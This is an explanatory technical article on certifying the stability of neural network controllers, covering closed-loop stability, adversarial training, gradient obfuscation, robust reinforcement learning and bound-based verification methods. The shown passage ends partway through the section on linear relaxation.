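# Certifying the stability of neural network controllers under perturbation and distribution shift

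## What it means for a controller to be stable

A feedback controller measures the state of a machine and uses the measurement to compute the machine's next action. Thermostats, autopilots and the balancing software in legged robots are all feedback controllers. Engineers call the system being controlled the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a robot arm or a power grid. The plant responds to the action, the controller takes a new measurement, and the cycle repeats, often many times a second. The plant and controller together form the closed loop.

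For most of the field's history, engineers wrote controllers as formulas, chosen so that they could prove how the control loop would behave. *Hyperlyve* (2026), a paper on stability proofs for neural networks, reports that engineers increasingly train neural networks as controllers instead, although it is hard to certify that the resulting loop is stable. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) points out two advantages of neural networks. A large enough network can approximate any continuous control law as closely as one likes, and small onboard hardware can evaluate it quickly, whereas the traditional alternative may require solving an optimisation problem at every step.

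A neural network controller can be "stable" in two senses. In image recognition, the word usually means that a network's output does not change when its input changes slightly. In control engineering, it means that the machine the network controls returns to where it should be. A network can have either property without the other, even when the system's state is a single number.

### The loop and the network inside it

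The plant follows the rule x⁺ = f(x, u), where x is its state, u is the action, and x⁺ is the state one time step later. The controller is a function u = π(x). Substituting it into the plant's rule gives x⁺ = f(x, π(x)), which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call the closed-loop map in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. In control engineering, stability concerns what happens when this map is applied repeatedly.

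The running example is the plant

x⁺ = 1.2x + u.

The target is x = 0. Without control (u = 0), any deviation from the target grows by 20% per step. The variable x is like the lean of a broomstick balanced on an open palm, though describing a real broomstick takes at least two numbers, its angle and its speed.

A neural network of the usual kind is a function built in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple bend. The commonest bend is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The controller u = −0.7x is itself a tiny ReLU network, since

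−0.7x = −0.7·ReLU(x) + 0.7·ReLU(−x).

Networks used in practice are larger but have the same ingredients. The networks of ACAS Xu, a system that issues turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions, have five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU units in six layers. Each ReLU unit that can switch between its flat side and its sloping side splits the input space into more pieces, each with its own linear formula, so the hand calculations below soon become impossible. Detailleur and colleagues cite a result that deciding whether a closed loop is asymptotically stable is in general NP-hard, even when the network has only one neuron. This means that no known method stays fast on every such problem as the problems grow.

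### Testing and certifying

A certificate is a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a property holds for every case in a stated set, including the infinitely many that nobody has simulated. If an engineer simulates a closed loop from a thousand starting states and it settles every time, the simulations show only that it settles from those thousand states.

The gap between the two is wide for networks with many inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between programs that try to produce such proofs. One of its benchmarks goes as far as altering all 150,528 input values of an image classifier. Even if each value could only rise by a fixed amount, fall by that amount or stay the same, the number of altered images would have about 72,000 digits.

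Testing is still useful because a single failure is enough to disprove a property. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, therefore first searches for a counterexample. It starts from many candidate inputs and adjusts each one step by step to bring the property closer to failing. It tries to prove the property only if it finds no counterexample. To do so, it computes bounds that hold over the whole input set, and splits the set into smaller pieces where the bounds are too loose. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

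Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists, however thorough the search. The α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark to the competition, SoundnessBench, in which some problems contain counterexamples hidden where standard searches tend to miss them. A program that treats a failed search as proof will get these problems wrong. A correct answer earns 10 points, while an incorrect one loses 150.

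### A stable output

Output stability means that the network's output stays the same, or within a stated tolerance, over a set of altered inputs. That set is the perturbation set. For a classifier, which gives each possible label a score and returns the label with the highest, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the standard form. Take an input x₀ with correct label y₀, and let the perturbation set contain every x′ that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

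the highest-scoring label at x′ is y₀, for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses a slightly different definition, which requires only that the network give x′ the same label it gives x₀. A network certified under this definition can therefore be provably stable but wrong at x₀ and everywhere around it.

The perturbation set can take forms other than a box of small, independent changes to each pixel. One benchmark in the competition uses the range of images that a camera would record if it moved by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another, for text, uses the smallest box that contains the numerical encodings of rewrites that preserve a sentence's meaning. For a controller with a numerical output, the natural perturbation set is the set of measurements that the sensor might deliver when the true state is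 x, and the natural requirement is that the action shift by no more than some tolerance, such as 0.1.

In the running example, the controller u = 0 gives the same output for every input, so it has output stability over any perturbation set, with a tolerance of zero. But a deviation of 0.1 grows to 0.12, then 0.144, and reaches about 9.5 after 25 steps.

### A stable loop

The controller u = −0.7x does worse by this measure, since any change in its input changes its output. But the loop becomes x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x, so the deviation halves at each step.

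This loop has asymptotic stability, a notion that goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 thesis. It applies to an equilibrium, a state in which the loop stays if nothing disturbs it. The definition that Detailleur and colleagues use has two parts. First, states that start close enough to the equilibrium must stay close to it. For every distance r, there must be a distance δ such that any state starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within r of it. Second, these states must converge to the equilibrium over time. The first condition is needed because a loop could return every state to the equilibrium after first sending it far away. Stability is global if convergence holds from every starting state, and local otherwise. The usual way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that falls at every step.

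In a linear controller u = −kx, the gain k sets how strongly the output responds to the input. The loop is then x⁺ = (1.2 − k)x, and the deviation shrinks exactly when 1.2 − k lies between −1 and 1, which means k must lie between 0.2 and 2.2. Below 0.2, the correction is too weak to overcome the plant's own growth. Above 2.2, it overshoots, and each swing to the other side is larger than the one before.

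The lower limit has nothing to do with linearity. Take any controller at all, a deep network included, that outputs 0 at x = 0 and whose output never changes by more than 0.2 per unit of input. Then |u| ≤ 0.2|x|, and

|x⁺| ≥ 1.2|x| − 0.2|x| = |x|,

so the state never gets any closer to the target. An unstable plant needs a controller that is sensitive to some degree. Someone who trained a network for this plant with no other aim than to make its output insensitive would be training it to fail.

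### Staying inside a set

Safety differs from stability and usually means that the machine must never enter certain states. Mathematically, this is expressed with an invariant set, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If the invariant set contains no dangerous states, a loop that starts in it will never reach one.

With u = −0.2x, the running example becomes x⁺ = x. The state stays where it starts, so every set is invariant and a loop that starts in a safe state remains safe. The loop is not asymptotically stable, because a nonzero state never converges to zero. With u = −2x, the loop becomes x⁺ = −0.8x, which is asymptotically stable. But if there is a wall at x = −0.3, a machine that starts at 0.5 hits it on the first step, because the next state would be −0.4. A proof that this loop converges would be correct, but it would not rule out the collision.

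### A limit on the action

So far the controller could push as hard as it liked. Real motors and control surfaces have limits, so let |u| be at most 1 from here on. The controller −0.7x then has to flatten out once 0.7|x| passes 1, at |x| of about 1.43. Two ReLU units are still enough to write it:

u = 1 − ReLU(0.7x + 1) + ReLU(0.7x − 1).

This equals −0.7x in the middle, −1 for large positive x and +1 for large negative x.

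When the state x is above 1.43, the controller applies its full push of −1 and the next state is 1.2x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x < 5. Starting from 4, the state goes to 3.8, 3.56, 3.27, 2.93, 2.51, 2.01 and 1.42, where the controller is no longer at its limit and the state starts to halve at each step. At x = 5, the push cancels the growth and the state stays at 5. Starting from 5.1, the state goes to 5.12 and then 5.144, and its distance from 5 grows by 20% at each step. The same holds for negative states with the signs reversed.

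The region of attraction is the set of initial states from which a loop converges to its equilibrium. Here it is |x| < 5. Better training could not enlarge it, because at any x ≥ 5 even the strongest permitted input toward the equilibrium leaves the next state at 1.2x − 1 ≥ x. The plant and the limit on u impose this bound on every controller, neural or not, and many controllers have a smaller region.

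This is a small case of the fact that no controller with bounded authority can stabilise an unstable plant from every starting state. In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, Stein (1989) argued that his colleagues did not take this fact seriously enough. The printed version, Stein (2003), gives the argument for linear systems. Along the direction in which the plant diverges, its tendency to diverge grows with the size of the deviation but the available correction does not, so beyond some deviation the controller cannot bring the plant back. The argument also covers limits on how fast an actuator can move, which were the limits that mattered in Stein's examples. In simulations of the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, small commands produced orderly responses. Larger ones drove the control to its rate limit, and then very little extra command was enough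 to make the aircraft diverge. Left uncontrolled in its worst flight conditions, the X-29 would double a small deviation in about 0.12 seconds (calculated from the divergence rate of 6 per second that Stein gives).

Stein's other aircraft example, a prototype of the Saab JAS-39 Gripen, was also unstable by design, and it crashed on landing on 2 February 1989. The pilot escaped with minor injuries. The official findings were not out when Stein spoke, but he relays press reports suggesting that the hardware had worked and that the control laws had become unstable when the control surfaces reached their rate limits.

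### An error in the measurement

The controller does not receive x itself. It receives a sensor reading x + e, where the error e can take any value of size at most ε and can change at every step. Near the equilibrium, where the limit on u plays no part, the action is −0.7(x + e) and the loop becomes

x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.7e, so |x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.7ε.

Applying the inequality t times from a start x₀ gives

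|x_t| ≤ 0.5ᵗ|x₀| + 0.7ε(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …).

The first term decays to zero. The series sums to at most 2, so the state settles within 1.4ε of the target. If the sensor is accurate to within 0.1, the state settles within 0.14 of the target. No better bound is possible for this controller, because a sensor that always reads low by ε holds the state at exactly 1.4ε. The band |x| ≤ 1.4ε is also an invariant set. The calculation assumes that the controller does not reach its limit inside the band, which holds for ε up to about 0.59.

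Li and colleagues state a general theorem that uses the same arithmetic. If a measure of deviation would shrink by a fraction κ each step without disturbances, and disturbances add at most ν per step, then a deviation that starts within any bound of at least ν/κ stays within that bound. Here κ is 0.5 and ν is 0.7ε.

The sensor error is a perturbation set, and 0.7ε is the tolerance within which the controller's output is stable over it. So output stability does contribute to the result. But it only contributes, as other values of k show:

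| k in u = −kx | Largest change in output from an error ε | Loop without error | State settles within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.2x | never settles |
| 0.3 | 0.3ε | 0.9x | 3ε |
| 0.7 | 0.7ε | 0.5x | 1.4ε |
| 1.2 | 1.2ε | 0 | 1.2ε |
| 2.0 | 2ε | −0.8x | 10ε |
| 2.5 | 2.5ε | −1.3x | never settles |

The controller with k = 0.3 has a steadier output than the one with k = 0.7 but leaves the machine more than twice as far from its target. The controller with k = 1.2 keeps the machine in the tightest band, although its output moves by more than the sensor error. Working out the last column from the second requires knowledge of the plant.

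### Why classifiers belong here

Much of the work on proving properties of neural networks concerns classifiers, and a classifier whose labels are actions is a controller. In ACAS Xu, for example, the networks score five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the smallest score.

In the running example, such a controller could be a classifier that chooses among three actions: −1 when x is above 0.5, +1 when x is below −0.5, and 0 in between. Its output is stable against a measurement error of ε at every state farther than ε from both thresholds. With exact measurements, every trajectory that starts with |x| < 5 enters the set |x| ≤ 0.6 and stays there, which may be all that safety requires. But the equilibrium is not asymptotically stable. Near zero the classifier outputs 0, so any deviation grows by 20% a step until it crosses a threshold. An action of −1 or +1 then moves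 the state back between the thresholds, and the deviation grows again.

The other reason is that most methods for proving output stability were developed on classifiers, mainly image classifiers. The benchmark list of the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe still reflects this, with traffic signs, household objects and several standard photograph collections. The techniques also work for controllers because a verifier requires only a function and an input set. Li and colleagues, for example, apply α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the competition in 2026, to control.

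The verification problem changes for controllers, though. According to its proposers, cersyve, a set of nine control tasks in the competition, differs from most of the other benchmarks in two main ways. The property must hold over the entire bounded state space, whereas an image benchmark covers only a small neighbourhood of each chosen image. The proof also requires the plant's dynamics as well as the network.

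### What a certificate has to name

A complete stability claim specifies a property, a set of cases, a model and a method of proof, and a reader needs all four to judge the certificate. For the small system, the property is asymptotic stability of the closed loop at zero, and the cases are all starting states with |x| < 5. The model is the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u with the clipped controller above, exact measurements and exact arithmetic. The method of proof is the given hand calculation.

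The property must be defined first because "stable" can mean many things. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that staying close, converging, and converging at a guaranteed rate "are not interchangeable", and that stability differs from safety. It calls for every stability claim to include its domain, its assumptions and its notion of convergence.

A certificate covers only a specified set of cases, such as a box around one image or a region of starting states. A proof for |x| < 5 does not cover a start at 5.1, and a proof about photographs taken in daylight does not cover photographs taken in fog. Distribution shift occurs when the conditions of use drift away from those of training or certification.

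Suppose the model is wrong, and the real plant grows by 30% a step when the engineer measured 20%. The same controller still works near zero, where each step now multiplies the state by 0.6. But the region of attraction has shrunk to |x| < 3.33, so a state that starts at 4, which the certificate covers, moves to 4.2 and keeps growing. The network is also part of the model. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a paper on deployed networks, treats the network as a theoretical object with real-valued parameters before it turns to computer arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while every actual run of a network involves rounding.

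Finally, the method of proof must be sound. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven, and a bug or a mathematical shortcut can make it unsound. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that earlier programs for certifying classifiers were unsound in ways that an attacker could exploit. Some of those programs relied on power iteration, a standard way to estimate how strongly a layer can amplify its input. The estimate may be too low, in which case the program can certify an input whose classification a small perturbation would still change.

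## Adversarial training as a way of teaching invariance

A network can label images very accurately even if its output is not at all stable under small changes to the image. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for the robustness of image classifiers, includes an ordinary network that correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% when an attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range.

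The standard remedy is adversarial training. At every training step, a program alters the inputs to make the network fail, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies or responds to the altered inputs correctly. The top networks on the leaderboard all use this method. It does not prove that a network is robust, although the paper that established its modern form refers to guaranteed robustness.

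### Training against the worst input

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L(θ, x, y), a number that measures how far the network's output for input x is from the correct answer y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced this objective with a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average, over pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

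The inner maximisation searches the perturbation set S for the alteration δ that increases the loss most, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that keep the loss low under that alteration.

Computing the inner maximum exactly is out of reach for a large network, so the program searches for it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For one image and a limit of 8, the search runs as follows:

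1. Start at a random point in the box of permitted images around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each colour value, its sign shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull back to the limit any value that is now more than 8 from its original.
5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

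In symbols, xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where Π pulls the image back as in step 4. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven rounds with a step size of 2. The optimiser then updates the weights as if the altered image were the training image, and the search starts again against the new weights. Ten rounds are now common, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that such a training step takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

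### What the perturbation set encodes

A function is invariant to a change in its input if the change does not affect its output. In the min-max objective, the label y stays fixed while δ ranges over S. Choosing S therefore means assuming that no perturbation in S changes the right answer for the task.

Data augmentation also teaches invariance, but more weakly. It adds randomly altered copies of the training inputs, such as cropped or mirrored photographs, and minimises the average loss over them instead of the maximum, so a rare alteration that causes a severe error has little effect on the average. Augmentation is easy to combine with adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues used random crops and flips alongside PGD.

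An engineer can also build the property into the network's structure. The plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u behaves in the same way on both sides of zero, so a mirrored state should get a mirrored action. Take any network h and use the controller

u(x) = ½(h(x) − h(−x)).

Then u(−x) = −u(x) for every input and any weights, without training. (Strictly, this is equivariance, because the output flips with the input. Replacing the minus sign with a plus would give invariance.) It also follows that u(0) = 0, so the target is an equilibrium. The two-line algebraic proof works because reflection is an exact symmetry that restores the original state when applied twice. Small arbitrary changes add up to large ones, which causes trouble for controllers.

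### Trained against the worst case, therefore stable in the worst case?

Mądry and colleagues correctly point out that if the true maximum of the loss is small enough, no permitted attack can succeed. A network that handles the worst permitted input therefore handles all of them. But adversarial training guarantees this for a machine in use only if the search found that maximum, the loss there was small, behaviour on training inputs carries over to new ones, and S contains the changes the machine will meet.

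PGD climbs to a local maximum, which need not be the highest. Suppose that for some input the loss depends on a single alteration δ between −1 and 1 as

L(δ) = ReLU(−δ) + 50·ReLU(δ − 0.9).

The loss reaches 1 at the left end and 5 at the right. From any negative start, PGD moves to −1 and returns a worst loss of 1. Between 0 and 0.9 the loss is flat, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. Only the 5% of starts above 0.9 lead to the real maximum, so a search with 20 random starts misses it 36% of the time.

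The problem seems to be milder in real networks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around individual test images and found many separate local maxima with very similar losses and no outliers. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist. The accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network also fell as the search became more thorough, from 56.1% against a single large step to 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. RobustBench's standard attacks later lowered it to 44.04%.

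Adversarial training that uses a weak search for attacks can leave a network with no robustness to stronger ones. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) covers attacks that change only a few pixels. Training with a one-step search produced a network with 0.0% accuracy under a strong attack on 20 pixels. A better-designed fast method reached 63.0% with the same architecture.

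A large part of the difficulty is generalizing from training inputs to new ones. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained one architecture against the same perturbation set with different mixtures of data. Trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images, it classified 56.85% of test images correctly under a 40-step PGD attack. When an image generator supplied 90% of the training images, accuracy rose to 73.77%. The attack and the network were unchanged, so the 17-point gain came from more examples, which suggests that the smaller training set had left much of the input space uncovered.

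Training on a perturbation set of small changes to every pixel does not expose a network to large changes to a few pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested publicly available CIFAR-10 networks against attackers who could alter 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels. Under the strongest attack, a network trained for small changes everywhere had 7.4% accuracy, while one trained for sparse changes had 31.9%. The network trained for sparse changes had about 75% accuracy under some of the other attacks.

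### Defences that only stopped the search

A defence can also score well by breaking the attacker's search while leaving the network as fragile as before. This can happen with the three-action controller from the running example, whose action switches from 0 to −1 at a reading of 0.5. If the true state is 0.45 and the sensor error is at most 0.1, readings range from 0.35 to 0.55. A reading of 0.55 changes the action, but the output is flat on both sides of the threshold, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays wherever it starts. An engineer who ran PGD from 0.45 would conclude that the output is stable, even though a reading picked at random from the range changes the action a quarter of the time.

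*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named this effect and showed how to get round three forms of it. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, so the attacker runs the real network forwards but uses a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. In the example, replacing the jump with a smooth slope would lead the search straight to 0.55. Stochastic gradients vary because the defence randomises the input or the network, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long chains of computation, and the attacker uses a change of variables to avoid differentiating through them.

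"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested new attacks on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. These defences were presented as able to withstand attackers with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks reduced six of those to between 0% and 9% accuracy when each defence was tested on its own, and partly broke the seventh. PGD training, one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

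Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs of gradient obfuscation, such as random sampling that finds failures where gradient search finds none, or single-step attacks that beat iterative ones. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as enough evidence that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that the list misses some cases, so it cannot establish whether a defence is sound. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. They also tested whether language-model agents could break defences. The best agent, using models from early 2025, broke 21% of 51 real defence implementations.

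### The best figures so far

As of April 2026, RobustBench ranks a network from Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value. They trained it on 300 million synthetic images. It correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that most researchers in the field use.

Higher scores have been reported, but there are reasons to be cautious about them. An add-on called MeanSparse seemed to raise the same network to 75.28%, but an attack using the substitution trick from 2018 cut this to 73.10%, below the network's score without the add-on. Another entry, a classifier with internal dynamics designed around Lyapunov-stable equilibrium points, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, then 64.20% once the attackers added perturbations computed on the network it was built from. Wu and colleagues report 74.97%,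 with 95.76% on unaltered images, but they measured it themselves with AutoAttack alone and RobustBench doesn't list it, so I would not read much into its lead of about a point over the top-ranked network.

All of these percentages are upper bounds, because an image counts as a success if the attacks tried so far have failed on it, and a better attack can only lower the score. One entry far down the leaderboard also has a proven lower bound. Its network was produced by certified training, which trains against computed bounds on the output, and it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack and provably at least 32.24% under any attack within the same limit, so a future attack could lower its score by at most 0.4 points.

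Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 96 networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with that of ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The leaderboard networks scored 7.59 points lower on average.

Scale alone looks unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited data. In a small study, they then showed people the altered images that fooled their best network. Human accuracy was also near 90%, because roughly one altered image in ten no longer fitted its original label, which the benchmark still counts as correct.

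### Too much invariance

Those mislabelled images show a drawback of the method that a better search would not fix. If S contains a change that alters the right answer, meeting the objective perfectly will cause the network to make mistakes. In an extreme case given by Mądry and colleagues, an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so a classifier robust to such changes would have to give every picture the same label.

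Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that the problem can arise without such large changes to the rules, and even without adversarial training. On handwritten digits and on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they could change what almost any image depicted without changing the network's internal activations. They blamed the usual training loss. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) connects the problem to training against small perturbations. Networks trained to resist ordinary adversarial examples, which change the prediction but not the true label, were more vulnerable than undefended networks to invariance-based examples, which change the true label but not the prediction. This was true even for changes inside the permitted set.

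If we require a controller's output to be exactly constant within distance ε of every state in a connected region, the output must be constant over the whole region, however small ε is. This is because any two states in the region can be joined by a chain of states in the region, each less than ε from the next. The output doesn't change from one state in the chain to the next, so it is the same at both ends.

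A classifier can be invariant to small perturbations without being constant, because photographs of cats and photographs of lorries may lie far apart, and its label can change in the gap between them. A plant's states have no such gap, so a controller that is invariant around every state must be constant. If the controller in the running example always outputs c, the loop is x⁺ = 1.2x + c, and the distance from the point −5c grows by 20% at every step, so no constant controller stabilises this plant.

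The right requirement is that the output changes by at most some tolerance τ when the reading changes by at most ε. This plant needs a controller whose output changes by more than 0.2 per unit of input, so τ must be more than 0.2ε.

Adversarial training can violate this limit without any sign of trouble in the loss. Suppose we train a controller u = −kx to imitate −0.7x from readings with an error of up to ε, using the squared difference between the two actions as the loss, and leave aside the limit on u. For k between 0 and 0.7, the largest difference at state x is

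(0.7 − k)|x| + kε.

At states farther from the target than ε, raising k towards 0.7 reduces this. At states closer than ε, raising k increases it. Minimising the average square over training states spread evenly across |x| ≤ 1 gives:

| Permitted error ε | Gain k after training | Loop without error |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5x |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.95x |
| 0.65 | 0.055 | 1.145x |
| 0.67 or more | 0 | 1.2x |

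The training does no harm when errors are modest. Past 0.5, the gain collapses quickly, and at about 0.61 it drops below the 0.2 that stability requires. The training objective doesn't include the plant's growth factor of 1.2, so nothing in the training would prevent this. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar collapse in image classifiers. Small networks trained against strong PGD attacks predicted one fixed class for every input, though the same networks could learn the task through ordinary training.

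### Policies that act over many steps

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, usually called a policy, by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a whole run. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang et al., 2020) adapts the adversarial setting to reinforcement learning. An adversary replaces the observed state s with some ν(s) from a permitted set, and the policy acts on ν(s), while the environment evolves from the true state s. This is the sensor-error model of the running example, x⁺ = 1.2x + π(x + e), with an adversary choosing e.

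An adversary in this setting has to plan over several steps, because training against the worst single action would miss how the effect of an error depends on the errors around it. With u = −0.7x, errors of +ε and −ε both shift the action by 0.7ε, which gives a one-step search no basis for choosing between them. Over a run, however, a constant error of −ε holds the state at 1.4ε, while an error that alternates in sign keeps it within about 0.47ε. With u = −2x, the alternating error is worse, driving the state out to 10ε, compared with 1.1ε for a constant error.

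*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) addresses this problem by also training the adversary, to make the policy's total reward as low as possible. Training alternates between the policy and the adversary. The learned adversary is stronger than a one-step search, but it is still a search, so it doesn't prove that the policy is robust. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that, under such an adversary, there may be no best fixed rule for mapping observations to actions, so the training may have no ideal policy to converge to.

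In a game, the opponent changes the true state as well as what the policy observes, and the set of possible attacks is much harder to write down. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) studied KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, after other researchers had beaten it with an attack built on stones arranged in a loop. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions based on that attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found more such positions.

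Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against the strongest KataGo network of late 2023. It won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, without using loops, by leading KataGo to give away two stones repeatedly. A human expert could reproduce the attacks they found. The result shows that after a year of training on one family of failures, KataGo was still vulnerable to another that a new adversary could find. It doesn't show that heavier training would fail, because a few tenths of a percent is a small amount of adversarial training and the new attack weakened more than the loop attack when KataGo searched further.

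## Proving output stability by bounding the network

When an attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed. A verifier can rule out all attacks at once, without searching for the worst input. It computes a bound that the network's output cannot cross anywhere in the perturbation set, and if that bound lies on the safe side, the output is stable.

### Stability as an inequality

Li and colleagues reduce the task to a single form: show that

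F(x) > 0 for every x in a box B.

A box gives each input its own lower and upper limit, such as a pixel's value plus or minus 8. For a classifier, F is the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the score of another label. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so each image has nine margins, and the label is stable only if all nine stay positive. If a controller's action u(x) must stay less than τ away from its value at x₀, then both τ − (u(x) − u(x₀)) and τ + (u(x) − u(x₀)) must stay positive. F can be any function built from a list of supported elementary operations, so it can include the equations of a plant as well as the network.

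A network with two ReLU units is enough to compare the methods:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

The second term is zero up to x = 0, so f rises from 0 to 1. After that both terms grow at the same rate and f stays at 1, so the true range is [0, 1]. The clipped controller from the running example is f in other units, with u(x) = 1 − 2·f(0.35x − 0.5). Inputs to f between −1 and 1 correspond to states between about −1.43 and 4.29, so proving that f stays in [0, 1] also proves that |u| never exceeds 1 for those states.

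### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU unit is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs zero. Once we fix every unit as active or inactive, the network is linear, and finding a counterexample becomes a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of these states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that a solver may have to check all of them.

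*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for every network would therefore also solve a large family of hard problems. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃".

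It is fairly easy to turn such a list into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause above becomes the unit

ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)),

which outputs 1 if all three parts of the clause are false and 0 otherwise. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Inputs between 0 and 1 would spoil the translation. A second output therefore adds up ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) over all the variables, which is zero if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. Asking whether the first output can reach 1 while the second stays at zero is the same as asking whether the clauses can all hold. VNN-COMP 2026, the verification competition, includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems along these lines. Their answers are known in advance, so they also test whether the verifiers are correct.

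NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method for linear programs. It lets units violate the ReLU rule temporarily and repairs the violations one by one. It splits the problem into separate cases for an active and an inactive unit only when these repairs fail. In their experiments, many units never needed to be split. Reluplex handled networks with 300 units, whereas earlier specialised tools had handled a single hidden layer of perhaps 10 to 20.

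### Interval bounds

A bound that is merely good enough costs far less than the exact minimum. Interval arithmetic gives the cheapest one. It starts from the range of each input and works out a range for every unit, layer by layer. The lower end of a weighted sum combines the lower ends of inputs with positive weights and the upper ends of inputs with negative weights. In the example:

- x + 1 lies in [0, 2], so ReLU(x + 1) lies in [0, 2].
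- x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1].
- f therefore lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2].

The computed interval contains the true range, as soundness requires, but is three times as wide. f could reach −1 only if x were −1 in the first term and 1 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it treats the two terms as independent, even though they share an input. In deep networks, this overestimation builds up from layer to layer. For the clipped controller, the bound shows only that |u| is at most 3, so it cannot prove a limit of 1.

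### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps the connection to the input by enclosing each unit between two straight lines. CROWN, a method from 2018, and its successors work this way. Suppose a unit's input z lies between l and u. If u ≤ 0, the unit always outputs 0, and if l ≥ 0 it always outputs z, so in both cases no approximation is needed. If l is negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

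where α can be any slope from 0 to 1.

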